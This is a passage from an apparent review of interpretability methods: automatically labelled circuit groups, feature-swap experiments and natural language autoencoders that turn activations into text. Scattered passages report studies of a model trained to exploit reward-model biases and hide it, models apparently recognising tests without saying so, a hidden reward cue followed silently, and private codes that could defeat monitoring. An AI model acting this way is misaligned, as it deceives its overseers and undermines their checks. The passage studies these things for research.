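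The instructions for GPT-5 mini address this by forbidding it to merge "X" with "say X" and requiring it to keep "suppress X" separate from both. But the quality of the descriptions limits how well it can separate them. GPT-5 mini is supposed to write "say" only when the evidence is consistent and to use the plain concept when in doubt, so features that promote "Texas" but lack clear examples will tend to end up in the "Texas" group.

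### Labels that miss a group's effect

After clustering, *ADAG* has language models describe what drives each group and what the group contributes to, then scores both descriptions with a simulator. It compares these with an expert's descriptions for the eight groups that Arora and colleagues had picked by hand in the Texas circuit. For input descriptions, the average correlations were about equal, at 0.77 for the model and 0.78 for the expert. For output descriptions, the model did better, at 0.81 against 0.65. The comparison somewhat favours the model, because *ADAG* kept the best-scoring of the model's 20 attempts.

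Another model then shortens each pair of descriptions to a label of a few words, and many of these labels are reasonable. When the researchers switched off the "Dallas Texas" group, the probability of "Austin" fell from 96.5% to 52.7%, and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Switching off "not[southern capitals]", a group that suppresses answers, raised "Austin" to 98.4%.

The second label leads to a wrong prediction on a question whose answer is Atlanta. Llama normally gives the wrong answer, "Georgia", a probability of about 63% and "Atlanta" about 34%, as estimated from groups whose removal made hardly any difference. If the group suppresses southern capitals, removing it should raise the probability of "Atlanta". Instead, "Atlanta" fell to 26.6% and "Georgia" rose to 72.3%. This is explained by a detail in the longer description that the label omits, which is that the group suppresses state names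 as well as capitals.

A model can also give the same group a different label when it writes the labels again. The paper lists group 36 as "Los Angeles California" in one place and "state tokens" in another. Only the first label would help a reader find the California step. In the larger model Qwen3 32B, removing a group labelled "Sacramento S-capitals" cut the probability of "Austin" for Dallas from nearly 100% to 1%. The researchers describe it in the text as a broad capitals group, but someone using the labels to simplify the diagram would probably have deleted it.

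The most consequential test used a prompt that sometimes gets Llama to give dangerous medication advice. The researchers traced circuits for more than 150 variants of the prompt, divided the neurons into 20 groups, and then switched each group off or doubled its activations on the original prompt. Without these changes, 28% of the answers were harmful.

| Group's label | Harmful answers, group switched off | Harmful answers, activations doubled |
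|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Safety refusal trigger | 28% | 66% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |

*Rates over 50 answers each, with standard errors of up to 6 percentage points, from ADAG.*

The first label fits the results well, because harmful answers became much more common without the group that redirects to safety. The next two labels suggest the same pattern, but the results contradict them. Switching off "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful answers, and doubling the "safety refusal trigger" more than doubled them. Doubling can disrupt a model, and it raised incoherent answers from 5% to 24%, but disruption doesn't explain why harmful answers disappeared when a supposed safety mechanism was switched off.

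The evidence for a label can also be misleading. Across the prompt variants, the more "medication safety deflection" contributed, the less often the model gave harmful advice (a correlation of −0.57). Without an intervention, this correlation would have seemed to confirm the label.

The label "Urgent medication reminders" illustrates a different error. The group it describes acts mainly at the last token before Llama's answer, and the researchers think it supports following instructions in general. If so, the group has little to do with medication, and switching it off prevents harmful advice because the model no longer does what the user asks. The label names the subject of the prompts because every prompt in the dataset was about that subject. Testing the group on unrelated requests would show whether the researchers are right, but the paper reports no such test. Elsewhere it calls the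 same group "medical pronouns", which doesn't describe the suspected role either.

### Grouping by responses to probe prompts

Birardi and Paulo try to determine a feature's role by observing it in several contexts. They start from an attribution graph for Gemma-2-2B and have a language model write about five probe prompts that vary the concepts in the original prompt. For the Dallas prompt, these include "The capital city of Texas is Austin" and "A state in the United States is Texas". They then record where each feature fires most strongly.

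Across the probes, one feature peaks on "is", "the" and "as", and its strongest responses come just before the word "capital". Birardi and Paulo therefore name it "Say (capital)". In the original prompt it peaks on "is", so that prompt alone might suggest that it detects the word "is".

Fixed rules assign each feature a role. A feature that peaks on the same content word in at least 80% of the probes is classed as a detector for that word. A feature in the eighth layer or later that peaks mainly on function words is classed as a "say" feature and named after the nearest content word in the expected direction. A feature with diffuse activity is classed as a relationship, and most of the rest are classed as broader concepts. Features with the same role and name form a supernode. For the Dallas prompt, this puts 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups, including "Texas", "Austin" and "Say (Austin)".

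A researcher can trace every assignment to a threshold, and no language model chooses the groups. But the probes can still bias the labels toward the expected explanation, because they already contain "Texas" and "Austin" and the rules can name a feature only after words in the probes. Of the 148 features that appear in both the Dallas graph and the equivalent Oakland graph, 15 are called "Say (Austin)" in one and "Say (Sacramento)" in the other, and four more change from "Texas" to "California". These features seem to do something more general, such as preparing to name a capital, and their specific names come from the prompt.

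### What the swaps establish

To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo try to replace one answer with another. For a swap from Indiana to Minnesota, they suppress the groups for Indiana, amplify the groups found on the Minnesota prompt, and check whether the model names Minnesota's capital. They do this in four domains: state capitals, authors of books with a given character, founders of companies that make a given product, and painters' first names.

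Each prompt has three kinds of feature group, which for capitals are the city in the question, the state and the capital. The researchers tried swapping all seven combinations of these groups, searched for a better strength when a swap failed, and counted the best result for each pair. Two controls use other features. The random control has the same number of features in each layer, drawn from outside the relevant groups. The influence-matched control adds the most influential features in the graph until their total influence equals that of the labelled features.

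| Domain | Labelled groups, best result | Labelled groups, fixed settings | Random features | Influence-matched features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 72.8% | 31.4% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Books | 77.8% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Products | 41.7% | 23.5% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Paintings | 18.9% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

*Successful swaps, from Birardi and Paulo. The influence-matched figure for paintings covers 56 of the 90 pairs.*

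The fixed settings use one strength for all three kinds of group, with no selection afterwards. The large drop in the second column shows that someone with only the diagram would often fail to redirect the model without trial and error. The labelled groups still beat the random ones. In single attempts at the same strength, random features succeeded in 4.6% of swaps for capitals and at most 0.5% in the other domains. The 4.6% is hard to reconcile with the table's 0.7%, which is supposed to be the best of several attempts, but both are far below the labelled result. For paintings, the labelled groups' advantage over influential features could be due to chance.

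The influence-matched control had fewer chances to succeed because it used only one set of features, while the labelled groups used seven combinations. Both included a search for the right strength. In an earlier version of a test with Dallas as the target, Birardi and Paulo used the labels to form the same seven combinations from influential features, and success was between 63% and 82%. Success fell to between 2% and 12% when they used the features as one unlabelled set. They consider this later version the fair one, but it removes both the labels and the extra attempts, so by itself it doesn't show which change made the difference.

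In a public graph for the Dallas prompt, a person grouped 22 features. The researchers used these groups to redirect the answers for the other 49 states to Austin and succeeded for 38. With the automatic groups they succeeded for 40, a difference too small to mean much. As another control, they shuffled the labels on the human-selected features, kept the seven combinations and the strength search, and succeeded for none. So extra attempts alone don't produce the effect, at least with such a small set, and it matters which feature has which label.

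The human groups needed four amplified features per attempt on average, while the automatic groups used about 97. Most of the features in the automatic groups are probably unnecessary for this swap.

A successful swap can also provide little evidence about the circuit. Amplifying "Say (Austin)" makes the model output "Austin", which confirms that group's name but not the route from Dallas through Texas. Changing only the intermediate groups tests the route better. At the fixed strength, this worked for 24.1% of pairs for states, 63.3% for books, 9.1% for companies and 1.1% for painters.

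The labels also don't show how groups combine. Changing the book and author groups together succeeded for 66.7% of the pairs. Also changing the character group, which should have made the new story more consistent, reduced the success rate to 5.6%.

Some failures come from labels that are correct but imprecise. When the researchers tried to redirect Vermont to Kansas, the model output Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, instead of Topeka, the capital. The "Kansas" group seems to represent cities in Kansas more than the link to its capital. In the products domain, they amplified the company group for the Oculus headset and expected the founder's name, Palmer, but the model output "Rift", the product's name.

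The random control also affects how much weight to give the interventions in the other two papers. Random features removed the original answer in 74–88% of attempts, and in three of the four domains they did so more often than the labelled groups. But they could not produce the intended new answer. These swaps amplify features strongly, so they disrupt the model more than switching off one group does. Even so, they show why a fall in the probability of the right answer is weak evidence for a label, and why the capitals test with GPT-5 mini needed random groups for comparison.

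### Necessary groups and sufficient groups

Switching a group off tests whether the answer needs it, while keeping only that group tests whether it is enough to produce the answer. The two tests can give different results, as in the example of the two routes from Dallas to Austin. Suppose the route through Texas and the direct shortcut each add the same amount to the score of "Austin", and the strongest competitor, "Dallas", has a score of 2.

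| Active routes | Each route adds 3 | Each route adds 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | "Austin" wins, 6 to 2 | "Austin" wins, 3 to 2 |
| Only one | "Austin" wins, 3 to 2 | "Austin" loses, 1.5 to 2 |
| Neither | "Austin" loses, 0 to 2 | "Austin" loses, 0 to 2 |

Either route is enough on its own in the first case, while the second case requires both. The two diagrams would still have the same boxes, labels and arrow directions.

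Arithmetic in Llama resembles the first case. *ADAG* traced all 10,000 additions of two numbers below 100 and divided the neurons into 256 groups. Unlike the groups from GPT-5 mini, many of these have names that refer to arithmetic, such as "sums near 42" and "correct even sums". Plots over all the problems support some of the names. For example, the "sums near 42" group is active mainly when the sum is about 40 or 140.

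For 18 + 24, however, the model's top answer stayed the same whichever single group in the circuit the researchers switched off or doubled. With "sums near 42" switched off, the model still gave 42 a probability of 93.8%, about the same as when they switched off groups that had almost no effect. The largest drop, to 70.3%, came from a group called "correct large addition". As with single features, an accurate label was a poor predictor of the size of the effect.

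Swaps come closer to testing sufficiency, but they leave the rest of the model intact. The "Minnesota" groups may be enough to change the answer with that support, but not to produce it alone. Birardi and Paulo calculate that 53% of the influence from the input to the output in the Dallas graph passes through their groups, compared with 30% for the human groups, so much of the computation remains outside both diagrams.

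*Through the Looking Glass* ran both tests on individual components of a small model with the GPT-2 architecture. Removing 13 components together changed a typical prediction. Keeping eight components at the position where the model makes the prediction was enough to preserve it, with all other feedforward units and attention channels there set to zero. Eight random components were not enough for any of 115 predictions. In 12 models from other developers, the sets that were enough contained between two and 16 components.

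These small sets are sufficient only at one position. The rest of the model still processes the earlier words in full, and attention can use the results, so eight components don't explain the whole answer. The corresponding test for a pipeline's groups would keep the features in the diagram, remove the others and check whether the model still gives the same answer. No such test is reported for any of the three pipelines.

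## Text trained to carry a whole activation

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of language models. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from that text alone. Unlike labels and circuit diagrams, an NLA doesn't rely on a dictionary trained beforehand. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained NLAs for three of Anthropic's Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Paulo and Belrose predicted each feature from its own label, whereas an NLA writes one text for the whole activation and is trained to make the reconstruction accurate.

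### From activation to text and back

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer's prompt contains a placeholder token and an instruction to describe a vector. The researchers replace the placeholder's embedding with the activation, scaled to a fixed length, and the verbalizer writes four or five short passages, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call an explanation. The verbalizer never receives the text the model was processing. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It takes the explanation as input, and a learned linear map plus a constant turns its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

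Training minimises the average of

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²,

the squared distance between the activation *h* and its reconstruction *ĥ*. The researchers first scale every activation to length 1, so the text has to carry the activation's direction but not its size. They report the quality of the reconstructions as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) ÷ (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²).

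Here *h̄* is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructions have an error of 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

A plain copy of the model writes nonsense when used as the verbalizer, because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 which four or five features a language model would use there to predict what comes next. For a history text that broke off inside the title "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty", Claude mentioned the unfinished name, the formal chronicle style and the cabinet meeting the text was about to describe. Claude had only the text, so its summaries are guesses about what the activation contains. The researchers then trained the verbalizer to write these summaries from the activation at the last token,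 and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This warm start usually gives an FVE of 0.3–0.4.

Reinforcement learning then improves the guesses. In the NLAs for open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes those with smaller reconstruction error more likely. The reconstructor learns from the same explanations by ordinary regression. A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the style of the warm start, because the loss doesn't require readable text. In some early runs without a warm start, the explanations became garbled while the FVE kept rising. The FVE grows by roughly the same amount with each doubling of training, and the finished Claude NLAs reach 0.6–0.8.

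Chalnev independently developed much the same method in *Cycle consistent activation oracles* but was more sceptical of it, concluding that the outputs lose a lot of information and are mostly guesses about the surrounding text.

### One layer at a time

An NLA explanation describes one activation at one token of one text, so each token needs its own explanation, whereas a label describes a feature wherever it fires. The verbalizer can use any words it likes, so it isn't limited to concepts that have their own feature. But the explanation doesn't list the activation's parts and their strengths, and as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can tell which part of the activation led to which sentence. The method is also slow because each explanation takes about 500 tokens, and they find it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

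An explanation covers the model's state at a single layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model. On the Dallas prompt, it could mention both Texas and Austin without showing whether one led to the other or both came directly from Dallas.

The choice of layer also affects what the text mentions. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known biases in a reward model, a program that scores answers during training, and to conceal this. Text from an NLA for a layer just before the midpoint mentioned reward-model bias. Text from NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned the model's individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the reward-model bias that connects them.

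Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave the verbalizer the activations from 28 layers of Qwen3-8B at once. Concepts injected at an early layer then appeared more reliably in its text. But the reconstructor still rebuilt only layer 24, and the training did not require the text to describe how the state at one layer became the state at the next.

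### Editing the text to change the output

The main evidence that explanations carry something the model uses comes from editing them. Claude Opus 4.6 normally completes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" with a line that ends in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model has written any of the second line, the explanation already mentions a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and the edited text through the reconstructor and took the difference between the two results, Δ. Then they added it to the model's activation at the line break:

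*h* → *h* + *α*‖*h*‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖.

When the steering strength *α* was 0.5 or higher, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

The edited text contained the word "mouse", so adding the difference might simply have made the model more likely to say that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asks Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contains a formula that rewards even ones, and the model almost always gives an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation of a token at the end of the formula, averaged the differences from five explanations, and added the result at that token. The model then gave odd numbers more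 often, and the effect was larger than with a random vector. However, the original behaviour depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it on the public version of the model.

Editing an explanation can also produce a change that works on other activations. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) trained an NLA on the small reasoning model Qwen3-1.7B and chose 35 points in one solution where the model was about to express doubt about its work. Each explanation ended with a prediction of the next words. Vitenko replaced that prediction with a sentence about continuing the derivation, averaged the resulting activation differences into one direction, and added it at paragraph breaks while the model solved other problems. On 1,319 school maths questions, the model wrote 45.8% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell by only 0.82 percentage points.

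The opposite edit, which replaced the prediction with a sentence about double-checking, produced a direction that did not add paragraphs of doubt, although subtracting the original direction did. So an edit's effect can't always be predicted from its meaning, at least for this NLA, which had an FVE of 0.63 on general text but only 0.30 on reasoning.

### Whether the words are a private code

Edits to a few words could succeed even if the verbalizer and reconstructor used language in their own way everywhere else. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by having a model rewrite the explanations before reconstruction. Paraphrasing them, translating them into French or shuffling the bullet points lowered the FVE only slightly. Summarising them in two or three sentences lowered it much more, as expected when information is lost.

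Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found the same in a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The typical rewrite moved the reconstruction by 2.1% of the distance to the reconstruction from a different conversation's explanation. Shuffling the words moved it by 15.2%. But one rewrite in twenty moved it by more than 25%, and Denamganaï could not identify those rewrites by reading them.

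These tests make a code based on exact wording unlikely, but they would probably miss a code based on meaning. Suppose the verbalizer always wrote "dog" for activations about cats and "cat" for activations about dogs, and the reconstructor had learned to swap them back. The loss would be the same as with the right words. Paraphrasing "dog" as "hound" or translating it as "chien" would probably not raise the loss much, because a language model represents these words similarly.

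### Putting the reconstruction back into the model

In all these editing experiments, the researchers added a difference to the original activation, so everything the text had failed to capture was still there. At an FVE of 0.7, that is 30% of the variance. A stricter test replaces the original activation with the reconstruction.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran this test on the couplet. They replaced the activation at the line break with the reconstruction from the edited "mouse" text, rescaled to the original activation's length. This did not change Opus 4.6's behaviour. In Claude Haiku 3.5, they used an NLA trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the model's plan for the rhyme, and the replacement consistently made the model produce "mouse".

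The Haiku result shows that text can be enough to replace a plan at one point in the model. The failure in Opus is harder to interpret, because the reconstruction may have been too inaccurate, or the model may also have stored its plan at other positions or layers, where the original activations were untouched. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest similar explanations for why steering worked only half the time.

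Neither result shows that a model can run with text in place of its activations. The replacement covered one token at one layer, and later tokens could still get information from the rest of the couplet through attention. The replacement also used the original activation's length, which the text doesn't encode. To compare NLAs with Paulo and Belrose's labels, researchers would have to replace activations with unedited reconstructions throughout many texts and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. A high FVE can't replace that test, because even a small missing part of the activation may be important to the output.

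### How often the claims are false

Explanations often contain false statements about the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, the Opus 4.6 NLA named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from a set of explanations and judge each against the text.

| Type of claim | Example | Supported by the text |
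|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text is about Korean dynastic records | 64% |
| Entity | The text mentions a figure named Jungjong | 28% |
| Detail | The text contains a certain quotation | 24% |

*Claims by the Opus 4.6 NLA about the text.*

Most of the false claims were still related to the subject. Claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so the researchers look for repeated themes and treat individual details with suspicion. These percentages cover only claims about the text. Claims about what the model intends or believes can't be checked against a transcript.

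Open models do worse. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked the four NLAs that Anthropic released and found that the input text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of their claims. Some of the unsupported claims could still be true of the activation, for example if the model expected a word that had not yet appeared. Others are plainly invented. For a text that gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one explanation offered Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

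Given only the same explanations, a judge model could pick the text's true continuation from ten options 97–99% of the time. Even false details in the explanations could help the reconstructor, since two of the invented surnames resemble "Grizzell" in spelling.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat with more training. When Lek and colleagues reran the training on three open models, unsupported claims and writing faults increased as the FVE rose, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96.

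Lek and colleagues also prove that the loss can fail to reward true information. Many activations may fit the same explanation, and the reconstructor has to give a single answer. If μ is the average of those activations, all of length 1, the lowest possible loss is

2 − 2‖μ‖.

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. Without an explanation, the average is zero and the lowest possible loss is 2. The explanation "east or west" is true and rules out half the possibilities, but the average of east and west is also zero, so the loss is still 2 and the verbalizer gets no reward for writing it.

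Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the text and has it remove the noise. If the noisy copy points roughly northeast, "east or west" is now useful because it rules out north. In three models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth in unsupported claims. Lek and colleagues note that it may still reward false wording.

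Bazzani and Mossing used a judge model to reward true claims and penalise false ones during the last 50 rounds of training, which made the claims considerably more accurate. When they used the same reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and full of hedges.

### Good reconstructions from false summaries

Since training starts from Claude's guesses, the final explanations might depend on whether those guesses were right. A 2026 robustness experiment on Qwen2.5-7B tested this by changing what Claude wrote for the warm start and keeping the rest of the training the same.

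Irrelevant additions disappeared quickly. In one version, the experimenters ended every summary with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. The verbalizer learned to repeat it, but reinforcement learning removed it completely within 100 rounds, or 12% of that stage. In another version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions, and the share of explanations mentioning Carthage fell to 0.6% within 200 rounds. The explanations have a length limit, so words that never help distinguish one activation from another waste space.

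Falsehoods were much more persistent. The experimenters told Claude to work out the relevant features and then write something related but entirely false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the art came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. After training, Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims in explanations of 1,000 new texts, counting a claim as plausible if it was true of the text.

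| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

An NLA can therefore reconstruct activations almost as well as the control while 99.3% of its claims are implausible. Training on reconstruction also made the normal NLA's claims less plausible. Only 7.6% were plausible at the end of training, which is close to the roughly 7% that Lek and colleagues, using a different judge, found support for in Anthropic's released NLA for the same model. The Opus 4.6 NLA's claims are far more accurate even though its FVE is lower, at 0.61, so FVE is a poor guide to which NLA's claims to believe.

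The experimenters propose two explanations. One is that a few true fragments supply most of the information used in the reconstruction. Even when told to write only falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly. Earlier work had found that deleting an explanation's final paragraph, which is about the last token, ruins the reconstruction, while deleting the other two paragraphs hardly affects it. The experimenters also trained an NLA on only the final paragraphs of Claude's normal summaries, and it reached an FVE of 0.67.

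The other explanation is that the falsehoods follow a pattern. If texts about Latin American textiles tend to produce claims about Portuguese villages, the reconstructor can learn what those claims indicate, as in the example of the swapped cats and dogs. Both explanations could be true, but the first is enough to explain most of the score, since the result for final paragraphs was 0.67 and the NLA trained on false summaries scored 0.68.

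*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) provides direct evidence for both mechanisms in different settings. In a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims to false alternatives, one at a time, and only about 2% of the changes noticeably lowered the quality of the reconstruction. That figure is a lower bound, because the test also missed most cases of a topic known to be in the activation. Paraphrasing did little harm, but hiding the content words ruined the reconstruction, so the general subject seems to matter much more than specific facts.

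In small artificial worlds where the true content of every activation was known, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes in all five standard training runs. The reconstruction depended on false statements that a separately trained reconstructor could not use, though it could still use the true ones. Both Qwen experiments used one small model, so the balance between true fragments and codes could differ in larger models.

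### Identifying a state and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that these failures follow from what reconstruction measures. Suppose someone explains a state by saying that it responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the state, and the second explains what it does. If the reconstructor can already find the right activation from the first part, the second could be missing or false with little effect on the score. Replacing the second part with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words changed the reconstruction.

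They apply the same distinction to Dallas. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first suggests how the model got there. The two descriptions would score equally with a reconstructor that recovered only Texas. Lindsey and colleagues did test the explanation itself when they swapped Texas for California, because the swap could have failed.

Denamganaï measured this gap with the reconstructor, scoring an explanation higher when its reconstruction was closer to the true activation.

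| Compared with the real explanation | How often the real one scores higher |
|---|---|
| Explanation of a different conversation | 100% (320 of 320) |
| Same explanation with one claim made false | 60.2% (95% interval 47–73%) |

*Results from Denamganaï. A coin toss would score 50%.*

In one case, the false version differed by a single word, "copyright" instead of "trademark". Such changes increased the angle between the reconstruction and the true activation by an average of 0.06 degrees, while the reconstructor's usual error was 22 degrees. Light paraphrases that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees. The reconstruction was therefore more accurate from a false explanation in the original words than from a true one in different words.

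This supports Šekrst and Geld, with two reservations. Denamganaï assumed that the original explanations were true, although many of their claims probably weren't. The experiment also altered only claims about the conversation, so it didn't directly test claims about what the model was doing. Claims about the conversation should be easier to get right.

Editing the part of an explanation about rewards changed the model's behavior, which looks like a counterexample. Šekrst and Geld reply that the new word directs the reconstructor to a different region of activation space. A wrong description of the same region would have received the same score, and the researchers learned what the state does only by steering the model and watching its output.

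That reply is right about the score, but the edits are still separate evidence, because each tested a prediction about the model that could have failed, and some of the predictions held. The edits mainly confirm that the reconstructor can turn words into a direction that affects the model as the words suggest. They are weaker evidence that the verbalizer's original claim was true. Adding a "penalty" direction might make Opus choose odd numbers even if the explanation had been wrong about what the model represented, much as mentioning a penalty in the prompt might.

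Researchers could separate these possibilities with a control: make the same edit in an explanation of an unrelated activation, or in a handwritten text, and compare the effects. If a handwritten text about rewards worked just as well, the verbalizer's reading would have added nothing. Vitenko explicitly leaves this untested, and the Anthropic experiments compared the reward edit only with a random vector.

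Better evidence for the verbalizer comes from cases where researchers checked its claims by other means. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations referred to Russian well before the model switched language, which led the researchers to find training examples that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated answers. In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand, and an attribution graph supported this. These are individual successes that the researchers chose to present, but they show that an explanation can be right about something other than the topic of the text.

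Such checks are hardest for the claims auditors care about most. On 10 of 16 standard evaluations, the explanations for more than 5% of transcripts indicated that Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested, and on seven of those its output never mentioned this. The share of such transcripts fell or stayed the same when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but they object to calling it a belief because a state that represented artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond in the same way.

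Bazzani and Mossing tested explanations on a causal question with a known answer. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a mark on a wrong option, then removed the mark to see whether it had caused the model's mistake. A judge had to determine this from the explanation. The judge's performance stopped improving after the first 100 rounds of training, although the reconstructions kept getting better. Performance fell on two other tests, which asked for the historical period of a text and the method behind a mental calculation.

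The activation may contain little information about what the model would have done without the mark, as Bazzani and Mossing suggest. In that case even a perfect description of the activation could not explain the mistake. If the activation does contain this information, the training doesn't reward the verbalizer for including it.

Šekrst and Geld propose a better check that uses the reconstructor. Researchers would edit the part of an explanation that describes what a state does and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support that part, and they should mark it as unverified. If it does, they can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies. With the control for handwritten text added, this would be a reasonable test of individual claims, and it would take less work than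 building an attribution graph.

### Describing the change between layers

Even a fully accurate description of an activation would leave out how the model computed it. One way to get closer to describing the computation is to describe the difference between two activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) does this with NLAs and uses word analogies to show that the resulting descriptions have compositional structure.

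Hao proposes natural language transcoders, which apply the method to the change across a stack of layers. The verbalizer receives the activation after the last layer minus the activation before the first, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild this difference from the verbalizer's text. Hao's first experiment treats all 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B as one stack. For the warm start, a teacher model received the input text and the model's most likely tokens before and after the stack, and described what the layers had strengthened, suppressed and resolved.

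The stack runs from the embedding to the final layer, so adding a reconstructed change to the embedding gives an estimate of the model's final activation, and therefore of its next-token prediction.

| | After the warm start | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| FVE | 0.119 | 0.503 |
| Cosine similarity with the true change | 0.667 | 0.818 |
| Same most likely token as the model | 11.9% | 29.5% |
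| Overlap in the five most likely tokens | 18.2% | 39.6% |

*Results on 5,000 new examples, from Hao.*

The reconstructed changes point in much the same direction as the true ones, but they produce the model's own top token less than a third of the time. The test used a small model and an early version of the method, and better reconstructions would surely help. Still, in this case, similarity between vectors makes the text look more adequate for running the model than it is.

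Hao also checked 100 explanations for whether the next token they predicted was plausible in context and whether they correctly identified which tokens the layers had promoted or suppressed. Twenty passed both checks and 24 failed both. The explanations did best when few continuations were possible, such as "of" after "ranks". They often predicted correctly that a date or name would come next but gave the wrong one. Some described a token as promoted because it was among the top final predictions, although the layers had lowered its score.

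The method is less closely related to ordinary transcoders than its name suggests. An ordinary transcoder learns how a layer's output depends on its input. Hao's verbalizer receives the change itself, without the input, and only has to describe it well enough for the reconstructor to recover it. Two different calculations that added the same vector would therefore get the same explanation. Applying the method to shorter stacks would show more of the intermediate stages, but explaining a stage would also require identifying which parts of the input produced the change. Hao plans to repeat the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model.
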